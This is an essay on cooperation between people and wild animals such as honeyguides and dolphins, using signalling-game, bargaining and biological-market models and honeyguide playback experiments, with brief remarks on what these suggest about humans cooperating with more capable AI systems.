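# Human–animal cooperation with little signalling, and what it shows about cooperating across capability gaps

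## Which partnerships count, and what a capability gap means here

In a few parts of the world, people get food by working with untrained wild animals. The best known is the greater honeyguide, an African bird about the size of a thrush that eats beeswax and leads people to wild bees' nests. Smith (2024), in *The Bird That Guides*, describes a honey hunt in Kenya's Mathews Range with Robert Lentaaya, a Dorobo honey-hunter. A honeyguide came chattering near their camp, and Lentaaya talked to it while the two men followed it across a river and up a wooded slope, until it stopped beside a nest in a rocky outcrop. Lentaaya quietened the bees with a smoking bundle of twigs, levered the rock open with a pole and bagged most of the comb. He threw a small piece on the ground, and the bird came down to eat it.

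Neither party could have explained the plan to the other, and each did something the other could not do. How much communication does this kind of cooperation need? Who gets the gains? People who work with AI systems more capable than they are would be in roughly the bird's position, so what follows for them?

### Cues, signals and kinds of partnership

Cram, van der Wal and colleagues (2022) give useful definitions of cues and signals in the glossary of *The ecology and evolution of human-wildlife cooperation*. A cue is incidental information that may change what an observer does but did not evolve for that purpose. A signal is an act that someone produces specifically to change another's behaviour.

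The same sound can be a cue or a signal. Honeyguides come to the noise of people chopping wood, which is a cue that humans are nearby. But some honey-hunters in Eswatini strike a tree with an axe to call the bird, which makes the sound a signal (Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues, *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 2025). The difference depends on why the act happens, which is hard to find out with a wild animal. Fishers in southern Brazil wait for a particular movement by a dolphin before they throw their nets, and they take the movement as a signal. If the dolphin would move the same way with nobody on the beach, the movement is a cue, and the fishers are just good at reading dolphins. Cram and colleagues leave open which it is.

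Interactions between people and wild animals can be sorted by their net effect on each side. If both gain, the interaction is a mutualism. If one gains and the other is unaffected, it is a commensalism. If one gains by taking food that the other has caught, it is kleptoparasitism. A mutualism needs no coordination. For example, bats that eat the insects around a house have a mutualism with the householder, who may never notice them.

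Human–wildlife cooperation is a narrower class, in which a person and a free-living animal each adjust their behaviour to the other's and both gain as a result. Cram and colleagues refer to a "common goal" in one place and a mutually beneficial outcome in another. The second wording is easier to defend because we can observe that a honeyguide got wax even if we don't know what it intended.

Some cases fall just outside the definition. Guiana dolphins in south-east Brazil drive fish against nets that fishers have left hanging on posts. The dolphins and fishers probably both catch more that way, but there is no evidence so far that either responds to the other, so this is mutualism without cooperation. Elsewhere, fishers reportedly steal fish that Indian Ocean humpback dolphins have cornered.

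Domestication is a different relationship, in which one species, typically humans, takes control of another's reproduction or care over many generations to make the supply of some resource more predictable. Dogs are one example. *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, a companion review by Van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), excludes domesticated and coerced animals. That makes sense for studying the biology of wild partnerships, but leaving out dogs would remove the most useful contrast available for questions about power, because dogs descend from wolves, and wolves may once have hunted with people as free animals.

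### The cases in the 2022 review

Cram and colleagues count up to 16 wild species with which people may have cooperated, including both firm and potential cases. Their map of known cases shows only six: the greater honeyguide, three dolphins, the orca and the grey wolf. Regular cooperation continues with the honeyguide, Lahille's bottlenose dolphin in Brazil and the Irrawaddy dolphin in Myanmar. Cooperation with the orca, the wolf and the Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphin of eastern Australia is historical.

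The active cases are also local. Van der Wal and colleagues count seven dolphin populations that cooperate with fishers or did so until recently, and four still do. Honeyguides work with people in scattered areas south of the Sahara, probably in more places than have been documented. Nobody had documented the practice in Eswatini before 2025, although it turned out to be common among boys who herd cattle. People in the Niassa Special Reserve in northern Mozambique still make a living from the partnership, and the birds lead honey-hunters to most of what they harvest, according to Mongabay's *Birds guide honey hunters to most of their harvest in Mozambican reserve* (2025).

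Ravens are a doubtful case. Hunters in North America and Europe treat them as a sign that game is near, and the ravens feed on the kill afterwards, but the birds may be giving off only cues. Other honeyguide species are also doubtful. Lentaaya told Smith that the Dorobo also follow the scaly-throated and lesser honeyguides, with a separate song for each species, and that both are poorer guides. Biologists have so far confirmed guiding only in the greater honeyguide.

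In every case the review accepts, the animal finds scattered food or drives it together, and a person with tools then makes it available to both. In all the wild cases, each partner also has an outside option, which is what it would get without cooperating. Honeyguides, for example, live largely on insects, and people can find honey without a bird, though more slowly.

We can only guess how such partnerships began, because behaviour leaves no fossils. Cram and colleagues propose six possible starting points, some of which involve no communication. A honeyguide sitting near a bees' nest would have been a cue for anyone looking for honey, and if that person broke the nest open, both ate. Calls, first from the bird and later from people, would have helped people find more nests. Dolphins may at first have had their prey stolen by fishers and later learned to benefit from the nets.

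In the same scheme, the partners may become competitors when prey runs short. Cooperation can also end in domestication, as it did for the wolves' descendants. The review suggests that keeping honeyguides, dolphins or orcas in captivity would probably take too many resources or undermine the benefit. If that is right, these animals stayed free partly because people would have gained too little from owning them.

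### The gap, ability by ability

A capability gap is better described as a list of differences than as a single ranking, because the partners' order is not the same for every ability. People tend to rank the human above the dolphin and the dolphin above the bird, but this hides what each contributes.

The animals are better than people at sensing. Dolphins locate fish in murky water by echolocation, and wolves find prey by smell. It is uncertain how honeyguides find bees, though Spottiswoode (2017), in *One good turn*, points to their unusually large olfactory bulbs, the parts of the brain that handle smell. The animals are also better at moving, since a bird can look over a stretch of woodland that would take a person hours to search.

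With tools, the advantage shifts to humans. Spottiswoode describes how Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique bind dry wood and green leaves into a torch, hoist it into the canopy on a forked sapling, and fell the tree once the bees have left the nest. A honeyguide that tries to get at the wax alone risks being stung to death. But the human advantage is limited. Earlier in Smith's stay, a honeyguide had led the two men to a nest high in a smooth-trunked tree about 30 metres tall. They had no ropes, so they walked away, and the bird followed them, calling.

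A shortage is less likely to set partners against each other when they want different parts of the catch. Honeyguides can digest wax and people cannot, so the two can share a bees' nest with little conflict. Orcas in Australia ate the tongue of a whale and left the blubber to the whalers. Fishers and dolphins lack this protection because both want the fish.

Planning and learning are the hardest to score. People set out on purpose, carry the right equipment and teach the craft to the young. But honeyguides appear to remember where nests are, and dolphins seem to learn the fishing from their mothers and from one another. Cram and colleagues say the mechanisms behind the animals' behaviour are poorly understood, so the evidence doesn't support a confident claim that the fisher out-thinks the dolphin in the minute before the net goes out.

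That leaves control, which can mean steering the joint task or having power over the partner's life, which is the power to kill it, confine it, choose its mates or drive it off its land. A partner can have one kind of control without the other. Eliupendo Laltaika, a researcher who grew up following honeyguides in Tanzania, says in Mongabay's *GPS bird points to the sweet spot* (2022) that the bird controls the honey-hunter's attention. A honeyguide decides where a group of armed men will walk for the next half hour, but it has no power over their lives.

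The two 2022 reviews describe who does what in each of the wild cases. Set beside working dogs, the differences look like this:

| Partner | What the animal can do that people cannot | What people can do that the animal cannot | What passes between them | Who controls whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeyguides (active) | Find bees' nests over a wide area; digest wax | Subdue bees with smoke; open nests with axes | Signals both ways: a chattering call from the bird; calls, whistles or axe blows from people | The bird steers the walk and people decide on the harvest; neither owns the other |
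| Dolphins (active in Brazil and Myanmar) | Detect fish in murky water; herd them towards the shore or the surface | Throw nets that split the school and block its escape | Movements that fishers read as a go-ahead, either cues or signals; in Myanmar fishers also tap the boat or slap the water | Dolphins start each round and can leave; fishing gear can kill them |
| Orcas (ended) | Find, harass and trap whales at sea | Harpoon a whale from a boat and bring in the carcass | Splashing that reportedly called the whalers out | Whalers held the weapons; orcas could leave |
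| Wolves (ended; known mainly from Indigenous accounts) | Track large prey and run it to exhaustion | Kill big, dangerous prey from a distance with spears or bows | Unclear; people may mostly have followed the wolves, a cue | Neither owned the other; each could kill the other |
| Working dogs (active; domesticated) | Follow a scent that people cannot smell; outrun people | Use weapons and tools; plan the job; supply food year-round | Trained commands and gestures one way; barks, posture and gaze the other | People control breeding, food and training |

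The last column does not follow from the others. Dogs and wolves have similar noses and legs, but wolves are free, while people decide how dogs are bred. For both the stronger and the weaker partner, skill at the task does not determine who controls whom.

In these partnerships, people have the fire, the nets and the power over the animal's life. If an AI system outdid people in most abilities, people would be in the animal's position. They would have something specific to offer, and much would depend on how the stronger partner behaved. The most important facts in each row are therefore about the animal, such as what the honeyguide got for its help, whether the dolphin could leave, and what happened to the orcas.

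Unfortunately, researchers also know less about the animal's side. They have measured how much faster people find honey and how many more fish they catch, but Cram and colleagues list the size of the animal's benefit as an open question. One reason van der Wal and colleagues infer a benefit to dolphins is that the dolphins often start the fishing themselves. That inference is reasonable, but "mutualism" requires a net gain on both sides, so using the word in some of these cases means assuming that the animal gains.

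### What each kind of evidence can show

In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), Spottiswoode and Wood use a mathematical model to argue that once hunters and birds share a local call, neither does better by abandoning it alone. This might explain why a call persists. The result depends on the gains and losses the model assumes, and fieldwork would have to test whether real hunters and birds face them.

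The same article also reports an experiment in which researchers played wild honeyguides recordings of honey-hunters' calls and, for comparison, recordings of hunters shouting their own names, which served only as a cue that a person was present. A playback experiment like this varies the sound and keeps other conditions as steady as the field allows, so it can show that the call itself changes the bird's behaviour, but not that a bird which answers such calls is better off over its lifetime.

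Learning how individual animals take part in these partnerships, and whether they benefit, requires following known animals for a long time. Cram, Lloyd-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Guides and cheats*, put coloured rings on honeyguides' legs to tell which birds led people to bees' nests and which only turned up for the wax. Observation like this can record what no experimenter could arrange, but comparisons between animals can mislead. Dolphins that fish with people, for example, may live longer than their neighbours because of the fishing or because they were different to begin with.

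There is little evidence besides testimony for partnerships with wolves and orcas. The scientific literature lacks detailed first-hand accounts of hunting with wolves. Van der Wal and colleagues think this is likely because the practice has ended and because some Indigenous groups have reservations about disclosing culturally sensitive knowledge to outsiders. Where a partnership continues, researchers can check some of what people tell them. In Eswatini, 77 of 80 honey-hunters told Nhlabatsi and colleagues that they had used honeyguides to find nests. On the one hunt the researchers joined, they saw the whistles, axe blows and smoke, but no bird led anyone to a nest. A single hunt doesn't refute the hunters' accounts, but for now the evidence for guiding in Eswatini is testimony. Testimony also sometimes conflicts with the reviews. Lentaaya told Smith of having seen a honeyguide lead a honey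 badger on several occasions, but both 2022 reviews find the evidence for such partnerships weak. All of this testimony comes from humans, which limits what it can show about the animal's side of a partnership.

Any lesson for AI depends on analogy, which is the weakest of these tools when used alone. The animal cases show that cooperation is possible despite a wide gap in abilities and little communication, but they are a selected sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how likely it is. Most wild animals ignore or avoid people, and only 16 of the thousands of species that people have hunted, fished or lived beside are counted as possible partners.

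## Theory: how little communication is enough, and who gets the gains

The partners in the wild cases could not have agreed beforehand on what their few signals mean, because agreeing would have required a language. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers an account of how such a small code can arise without prior agreement and how much it can help the partners. Related models deal with how partners divide what they produce together. Economists and philosophers devised several of these models with people in mind, so each model's assumptions about the players matter.

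### How a code can arise without a language

In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis set out the problem as a game, which *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) describes. Nature picks a state of the world at random. One player, the sender, sees the state and sends a signal. The other, the receiver, sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver picks it, both players get the same reward, and otherwise both get nothing. The signals mean nothing at the start. If the act comes to match the state every time, the players have what Lewis called a signalling system.

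The smallest version has two states, two signals and two acts. It has two signalling systems, since signal A can stand for state 1 and B for state 2, or the reverse. Both work equally well, so the choice between them is purely a matter of convention. The various ways honey-hunters call the bird look like conventions of this kind.

Lewis assumed that the players choose rationally, and that each knows the game and knows that the other knows it, as *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* explains. A honeyguide is unlikely to reason this way. Skyrms replaced the reasoning with natural selection or very simple learning.

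The learning works like drawing coloured balls from urns. The sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each signal. According to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the urns commonly start with equal weights, meaning one ball for each option. The sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state, and its colour decides the signal. The receiver then draws a ball from the urn for that signal, and its colour decides the act. Both players return their balls, and if the act was right, each adds another of the same colour to the urn they drew from.

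Suppose the first success comes in state 1, with signal A and act 1. The next time state 1 comes up, the chance of success rises from 50% to 61%. In state 2 it falls to 42%, because signal A now tends to prompt the wrong act. But this makes B the better signal for state 2, so later successes there are more likely to come with B, and one lucky guess has tilted both players towards using A for state 1 and B for state 2.

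Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues analysed this urn scheme in *Learning to signal* and found that, with two equally likely states, the learners end up in a signalling system with probability one. The learners only have to notice whether a round went well and tend to repeat what worked. They don't have to understand each other's minds.

Natural selection can also establish a code. In the standard model, called the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share p of the population changes at the rate p × (U − Ū), where U is the strategy's average payoff and Ū is the average for the whole population, so strategies that do better than average spread. In the two-state game with equally likely states, almost every starting population evolves to use one of the two codes.

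Skyrms once wrote that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty" but later retracted the claim. Meaning can fail to emerge when one state is much more common than the other. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a case where state 1 occurs 90% of the time. A receiver who ignores all signals and always does act 1 is right 90% of the time. If the senders signal without regard to the state, a newcomer who heeds them is right only half the time. The population can therefore settle into pooling, where signals carry no information and receivers ignore them.

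How often this happens depends on how much the players experiment. Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger, whose work Skyrms reports, added a small, equal rate of random variation for senders and receivers. Signalling then always evolved when the more common state had a probability below about 0.78. Above that, populations sometimes got stuck in pooling. If receivers experimented twice as often as senders, signalling evolved whatever the probabilities of the states. Pooling also does less harm when it is most likely, because a player who always guesses a very common state is rarely wrong.

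With more states, learners can settle on a code that only partly works. In simulations with three equally likely states, three signals and three acts, 4.7% of runs ended in partial pooling, where the population uses one signal for two of the states and succeeds only two times in three. Barrett (2006) found that urn learners can get stuck in the same way once there are more than two states, and that this is more likely when some states are more common than others. But Shearer has since proved that a different learning rule, which is also undemanding, reaches an optimal code for any number of states and any odds. So whether a pair gets stuck depends partly on how they learn, and biologists do not know what learning rule a dolphin or a honeyguide uses.

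A shortage of signals does less harm. Skyrms reports that simulated learners with only two signals for three states always reached the best possible result, being right two-thirds of the time. When there are more signals than states, the extra ones tend to remain in use as synonyms.

The game assumes three things that may not hold for animals. Sender and receiver must find out promptly whether they succeeded, but a honeyguide may get its wax long after the call that led to it. They must also play often enough to learn. Most importantly, they must want the same outcome in every state.

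### What one cue is worth

An invented example shows how much a single yes-or-no cue can contribute. Suppose a fisher stands in murky water where fish are in reach 10% of the time. A catch adds 10 to the fisher's payoff, and each cast of the net subtracts 1. A fisher who casts blindly averages 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 per cast, no better than staying at home.

Now suppose a dolphin makes a certain movement whenever fish are in reach and never otherwise. The fisher casts only then, which is one time in ten, and makes a net gain of 9 each time, so the average rises to 0.9 per opportunity. This is the most that any information about the fish could be worth, however rich the language used to convey it.

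The cue carries little information. One bit is the information in the answer to a question as uncertain as a fair coin toss, and the fisher's question is less uncertain because the answer is usually no. A "yes" carries 3.32 bits because it is surprising, and a "no" carries only 0.15. The average, weighted by how often each answer comes up, is about 0.47 bits.

A less reliable cue still works well. Suppose the dolphin makes the movement 80% of the time when fish are there and 5% of the time when they are not. The hits bring in 0.1 × 0.8 × 9 = 0.72 and the false alarms lose 0.9 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.045, for a net gain of 0.675. When the dolphin makes the movement, there is a 64% chance that fish are there. This cue carries about 0.21 bits, less than half as much information as the perfect one, but yields three-quarters of the gain.

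That depends on casts taking little effort. If each cast took effort worth 5, a perfect cue would yield 0.5 and the flawed one only 0.175, because each false alarm would waste more effort. A fisher with a light net can put up with an unreliable dolphin more easily than a crew that has to launch a boat.

The code is also easier to start when heeding a meaningless signal does little harm. In Skyrms's example, where one state occurs 90% of the time, heeding such a signal cuts a receiver's success from 90% to 50%. In the fishing example, it loses nothing on average, because a blind cast breaks even. Skyrms uses predators, which are rare but too dangerous to ignore, to make the general point that high stakes in a rare state can make up for its rarity. Signalling can then evolve almost surely again.

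If the dolphin's movement is a cue, only the fisher has to learn anything, which is easier than both of them developing a shared code. The calculation requires the fisher to have a rough sense of the odds, which long experience could supply, and it counts only the fisher's gain. If the movement is a signal, the dolphin needs a reason to keep making it, and that reason may not serve the fisher's interests.

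### When the partners want different things

If the splash from every cast scattered fish towards a dolphin, the dolphin would benefit even when the net came up empty, so it would do best to signal all the time. The signal would then carry no information, and the fisher would gain nothing by following it.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a better-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then acts in a way that affects them both. When their interests overlap but do not coincide, the sender in equilibrium reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The further apart their interests are, the fewer ranges there can be.

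Chick begging, an example in *Evolutionary dynamics of hyperbolic language*, illustrates this. Suppose a chick's hunger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The parent wants to bring exactly that amount of food, and the chick wants slightly more, by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the amount it wanted and the amount the parent brought. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

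Exact reports fail. If b is 0.05 and the parent believes whatever it hears, a chick with a hunger of 0.40 will claim 0.45, and the parent will learn to discount every report. Reports in broad categories can work, because a chick that exaggerates has to claim a whole category higher and would get much more food than it wants.

For the categories to hold, a chick exactly on the boundary between two of them must be indifferent between the parent's two responses. Its ideal amount, which is b more than its true hunger, must therefore lie halfway between the two amounts the parent would bring. Because the parent brings the midpoint of each category, each category must be 4b wider than the one below it. With N categories, the extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 to leave room for the lowest category.

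With a bias of 0.05, three categories fit because they need only 0.6 of the total width of 1, but four would need 1.2. The three categories run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1. The lowest is the narrowest because a chick has little reason to pretend that it is nearly full. With a bias of 0.25, two categories would need the whole width, leaving nothing for the lowest one. The chick can then send only one message, which conveys no information because it never varies.

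Three messages still reduce the parent's average squared error by 81% compared with having no information. Communication can therefore remain very useful even when moderate disagreement makes it imprecise.

The limit applies to messages that take no effort or resources to send, that nobody can check, and that the sender chooses for their effect. Honey-hunters can check a honeyguide's call by seeing whether it leads to a nest, and a bird that often misled people could lose its followers. Signals that do take effort or resources can also be credible when a sender with less to show would lose more than it gained by sending them.

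Cues are exempt for another reason. A dolphin that dives only to catch fish has no motive to exaggerate, so a fisher can trust the dive even if the two compete for every fish. This may not last, because if casts affect what the dolphin eats, it could learn to dive to influence the fisher, and the conflict of interest would then matter.

The players in Crawford and Sobel's model know how far apart their interests are and draw correct inferences from the odds. Animals probably do neither, though selection or learning might bring them to a similar result. It is also unclear what keeps signals between species honest in practice. *Group Report* (Bergstrom, Bronstein and colleagues, 2003), a survey of research on mutualism, listed this among the field's unsolved puzzles.

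### Splitting the surplus

Good communication can raise what two partners produce without determining how they divide it. The best-known model of the division is John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options. When both sides value the output in the same units, each gets its outside option plus half the surplus.

Suppose two partners produce 100 together. The stronger could get 40 without the other, and the weaker could get 10. The surplus is 50, which they split equally, so the stronger gets 40 + 25 = 65 and the weaker gets 10 + 25 = 35. The stronger partner's share, x = 65, maximises (x − 40)(90 − x).

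The other rows of the table change only the outside options.

| Situation | Stronger side's option | Weaker side's option | Surplus | Stronger gets | Weaker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40 | 10 | 50 | 65 | 35 |
| A substitute appears for the weaker side | 80 | 10 | 10 | 85 | 15 |
| The substitute improves | 95 | 10 | None | 95, alone | 10, alone |
| The weaker side loses its alternative | 40 | 0 | 60 | 70 | 30 |

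In the second row, the weaker partner works as well as before and the pair still produce 100, but the weaker partner's share falls from 35 to 15 because the stronger one could now get more alone than before. A fisher who buys a sonar set, for example, might keep working with dolphins but have much less reason to leave them any fish. Once the stronger partner's option passes 90, the two can get more in total by working separately, so the partnership ends even though neither has cheated.

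The last row illustrates power. The stronger side gains 5 just by destroying the weaker side's alternative, although this adds nothing to what the two sides produce. A person who clears the land an animal feeds on could have this effect without intending it. Bergstrom and colleagues similarly say that one party has power over another if it can gain by threatening punishment and the other has no comparable reply.

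Economists disagree about how to count outside options. In some models, an option matters only if someone would take it. The starting case then splits 50–50, since 40 is less than half of 100, and the second row splits 80–20. The exact shares differ, but in both kinds of model a good enough substitute takes away most of the weaker side's gains, and the partnership breaks up at the same point.

A more serious objection is that animals do not bargain. Nash's solution assumes that the partners reach an efficient agreement and stick to it. Hammerstein and Noë (2016), in *Biological trade and markets*, think theory of this kind has little relevance to biology because it "assumes cooperation instead of explaining it". Animals have no courts to enforce a deal, so a trade lasts only if each side does best by keeping its part. Hammerstein and Noë therefore expect most stable trades in nature to leave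 some gains unrealised.

A honeyguide can choose whether to lead people and whether to return to the same people or avoid them, but it cannot bargain for 35% of the comb, so the numbers in the table are a poor prediction of any real share. The direction of the effect is more believable, because it depends only on partners with better alternatives being more willing to leave.

### Choosing partners

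An animal that cannot negotiate may still be able to switch partners. In the 1990s, Noë and Hammerstein built a theory of "biological markets" on this kind of choice. In these markets, traders exchange goods or services, and at least one side can choose its partners. Competition to be chosen then affects how much each side gives and gets.

Biologists had mostly used a different model, in which two individuals interact repeatedly and can't change partners. Each could gain in the short term by cheating, but is deterred because the other would cheat in return. The logic is sound, but Hammerstein and Noë found that almost half a century of research had produced few convincing examples in nature. Bergstrom and colleagues predicted that nobody would ever observe this kind of reciprocity between species. It requires a good memory for individuals and what each of them did, which is much more than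 an animal needs to leave a bad partner.

The bargaining example shows why choice of partner matters. Suppose there is a second weak partner, which could be another member of the same species, just as good as the first and also able to get only 10 alone. The stronger side can now produce the same 100 with either, and either would accept slightly more than 10. The stronger side's outside option is therefore close to 90, and the weak partner's share drops from 35 to little more than 10.

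Experiments support this, though most of the evidence comes from trades within a species. Hammerstein and Noë describe a study of wild vervet monkeys in which researchers enabled one low-ranking female to provide food to her group. The others groomed her more. When the researchers gave a second female the same ability, the first one's grooming benefits fell significantly. Between species, cleaner fish give better service to clients that can visit a rival cleaner.

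*Market forces influence helping behaviour in cooperatively breeding paper wasps* tested in the field whether subordinates help less when they have more outside options. To check first that the wasps had alternatives, the researchers waited for a new female to join each of 32 groups, then removed the nest and all its other residents. At least 24 of the 32 joiners went on to join other established nests or start new ones with others. Of 34 low-ranking residents treated the same way, 17 did so. When the researchers increased the outside options of subordinates, they foraged less for their groups. The dominant females apparently had to accept less help in return for group membership.

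How the gains are split depends on which partner is easier to replace, so the theory gives no general answer about whether the more capable species gets the better deal. A honeyguide with only one group of hunters in its range has no other partners to choose from, however many bees' nests it knows. The hunters do have a choice if several birds compete to lead them. If birds are scarce and hunters plentiful, the birds could have the advantage instead.

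*Game theory in biology* points out that partner switching can help cheats rather than punish them, because a cheat can exploit one partner quickly and move on to the next. This is harder when cheats are easier to detect or when finding a new partner takes time or effort. Fishers who meet the same few dolphins every day are better protected than a traveller who follows an unknown bird once.

The theory also requires animals to compare partners, though they may do so only roughly. Hammerstein and Noë describe a kind of emotional book-keeping in which each good or bad encounter slightly shifts an animal's attitude to a partner. One meal in which the partner shares little would then change little, but many such meals in a row might end the relationship. Someone observing for only a few weeks could easily miss the effect.

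Some partnerships may not need bargaining or vigilance. If people leave beeswax behind because they have no use for it, the bird's reward is a by-product of the harvest and nobody has to enforce it. Bergstrom and colleagues proposed that every mutualism between species began with such a by-product on at least one side. But the reward lasts only as long as the habit that produces it. If people find a use for the wax, a bird that cannot go elsewhere has no protection against losing it.

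Force is a major omission from market models. Noë and Hammerstein originally excluded goods that a trader can take by force, to keep the models simple, but they now say that theft and coercion should be included. The omission is hard to ignore when wild animals work with armed people. With dogs, the owner has most of the freedom to choose a partner.

### The Red King effect

Shares can also change over generations, as each species adapts to the other. Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) argued in *The Red King Effect* that mutualisms can favour the slower-evolving species, making it likely to gain a disproportionate share. Biologists often expect the faster-evolving species to do better, as in a race between predator and prey, and call this the Red Queen effect.

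Gokhale and Traulsen (2013), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, restate the model in simple terms. A member of one species meets a member of the other, and each is either generous or selfish. If at least one is generous, both receive a benefit of 2. If only one is generous, it loses 1 and ends up with 1, while the selfish partner keeps 2. If both are generous, they split the loss and get 1.5 each. If both are selfish, they get nothing.

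An individual does better by being selfish when more than two-thirds of the other species are generous, and by being generous when fewer are. Evolution therefore has two stable end points, and at each, one species is entirely generous and the other entirely selfish. Both still gain from the partnership, but the selfish species gets twice as much.

How fast each species evolves can affect which one gains more. If fewer than two-thirds of each species start out generous, generosity is at first the better strategy for both, and the faster-evolving species becomes generous first. The slower one then does better by staying selfish, and it gets the larger share. In their book chapter *The Red King Effect*, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2003) compare this to bargaining, in which the slower species is like a negotiator who cannot back down.

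Now suppose that more than two-thirds of each species start out generous. Both species then do better by being selfish, but the faster one becomes selfish first and the slower one has to be generous, so the difference in speed now hurts the slower species. If one species starts above two-thirds and the other below, speed makes no difference, and the species that starts out more generous ends up with the smaller share.

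The Red King effect is therefore a claim about how many starting points lead to each outcome. If every mix is equally likely, both species start below two-thirds in four cases out of nine and above it in one out of nine. A species that hardly evolves would get the larger share from two-thirds of all starting points. But real partnerships do not start from a random mix, and a partnership that began with a lot of generosity on both sides would favour the faster species.

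Larger groups can reverse the result. Gokhale and Traulsen kept the same benefit and cost but put 20 players in each interaction, with one generous player still enough to produce the benefit for everyone. The tipping point fell from 67% generous to about 6%. Selfishness was then the better strategy from almost any starting mix, and the faster-evolving species usually became selfish first. When they made one species evolve eight times as fast as the other, most starting points favoured the slower species in the two-player game and the faster one in the 20-player game. This matters for human–animal partnerships because they can involve more than two players, as when a row of fishers waits for a dolphin.

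Gao, Li and Wang (2015), in *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, added rewards for cooperating. Large enough rewards moved the advantage in a multiplayer game back to the slower-evolving species. Unequal payoffs or unequal numbers of partners could also change which species had the advantage. When both species evolved at the same speed, the one with fewer participants in each interaction did relatively better.

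Veller, Hayward and colleagues (2017) made the most important correction in *The Red Queen and King in finite populations*. They use k for the payoff each side gets when both give way, which is 1.5 in the game above. The tipping point is then 1/(3 − k), which is above one-half only if k is greater than 1. Most starting points therefore favour the slower species when k is above 1 and the faster species when k is below 1. Veller and colleagues consider the lower values more interesting, because both species then do better under either lopsided arrangement than when both give way. For example, two partners may have to divide two different jobs, and neither gains if both do the same one.

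They also studied populations of limited size, where chance can occasionally spread a harmful mutation. A pair of species can then drift from one end point to the other. Over a long enough time the starting mix stops mattering and the short-run results reverse, so the Red King effect appears when k is small and disappears when k is large.

Generation time and mutation rate, the most obvious measures of evolutionary speed, have almost no effect on this long-run result when mutations are rare. Population size and the strength of natural selection matter much more. In one calculation with 100 individuals of each species, Veller and colleagues raised the strength of selection on one species from 0.15 to 0.16. The ratio of time spent at that species' preferred end point to time spent at the other end point rose by 35% when k was 1.5 and fell by 30% when k was 0.8.

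In simulations of small populations, the long run began after roughly 1,000 to 10,000 generations. In large populations under strong selection, it may take so long to arrive that the starting point still determines the outcome.

The models do not support the conclusion that honeyguides get the larger share of the gains from working with people because they are the slower side. Human customs can change within a generation and the birds' inherited traits cannot, but both species also learn within their lifetimes. Nobody has measured k for this partnership or knows how it started. In the basic Red King game, pairs form at random and nobody can refuse to play, but a fast-changing partner that can leave or replace the other does not have to give in to one that cannot change.

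## Playback experiments with honeyguides

According to the models, two species could develop a code by trial and error alone, but that doesn't mean honeyguides and people have one. Honey-hunters say that their calls bring the bird, but they would have the same impression if it flew towards any human noise. To find out whether honeyguides respond to the calls in particular, Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues played recorded sounds to wild honeyguides, first in Mozambique and later in Tanzania.

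### What passes between bird and hunter

A hunt often begins with a call from the hunter. Yao honey-hunters in Niassa make a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", and Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania whistle a tune. Elsewhere people shout or, as the University of Cape Town describes, whistle with snail shells or hollow fruits. The Yao make their call only when dealing with honeyguides, Spottiswoode notes, so it is better evidence that someone wants honey than an ordinary voice. Honeyguides also approach people who have not called.

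Hunters, in turn, learn from the bird's chatter that a honeyguide is nearby and ready to lead. They learn the direction by following the bird as it flies from tree to tree, still chattering. Hussein Isack, who studied guiding with the Boran people of northern Kenya in the 1980s, found that the birds lead people mainly by sound, but often by sight as well (Lloyd-Jones 2024, *Cooperation, ecology and behaviour in the honeyguide-human mutualism*). The hunters keep calling as they walk, which they say holds the bird's attention. The calls also give the bird evidence that they are still following.

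A hunter has to know what the honeyguide's chatter means, but most of the guiding needs no code because the bird's flight shows the way directly, as a person does by walking ahead. This helps to explain how so few signals can lead people to one particular tree in a large woodland.

The bird's call changes near the nest, and then the bird perches and goes quiet. Brian Wood, an anthropologist who works with the Hadza, told NPR Illinois (2023) that the silence is their signal "to really start looking". The silence may be a cue rather than a signal, if the bird goes quiet because it has nothing left to do. The hunters still have to find the nest. Yao hunters scan the branches and knock on trunks with their axes so that bees fly out and reveal the nest.

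From then on the partners hardly need to communicate. The bird waits while the men use smoke and axes to get at the comb. When they have gone, it flies down to whatever wax they left behind. How much they leave varies between groups of hunters.

### The 2016 experiment

Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the honey-hunting call "brrr-hm" works as the Yao say it does. Spottiswoode and two honey-hunters made 72 walks of 15 minutes each through the Niassa bush. They walked in a straight line without talking, while a speaker played a recording every seven seconds. The recording was the honey-hunting call on a third of the walks, a honey-hunter saying his own name or the Yao word for "honey" or "honeyguide" on another third, and a ring-necked dove on the rest.

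With the call, the chance that a honeyguide would guide the party rose from about 33% to 66%, and the chance of finding a nest that way rose from about 17% to 54%. Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016) reproduces the results for each sound. They work out to guiding on 16 of 24 walks with the call, 6 of 24 with the human words and 8 of 24 with the dove. The party found nests on 13, 4 and 4 of those guided walks, respectively.

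The other two sounds are needed to interpret the 16 guided walks, because honeyguides come to people even without the honey-hunting call. On every walk, the sight or sound of three people moving through the bush could have attracted a bird. The dove recordings show how often a bird turned up when the walkers were accompanied by an irrelevant noise. The human words added a voice, which made no detectable difference. Something specific to the honey-hunting call therefore drew the extra birds. The researchers found that louder recordings were no more successful, so loudness does not explain the effect.

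The hunters' belief that the call also keeps a bird guiding is harder to assess. Once a bird had started guiding, the party found a nest on 13 of 16 walks with the call and on 8 of 14 with the other sounds. The difference fits their belief, but with so few walks it could easily be due to chance.

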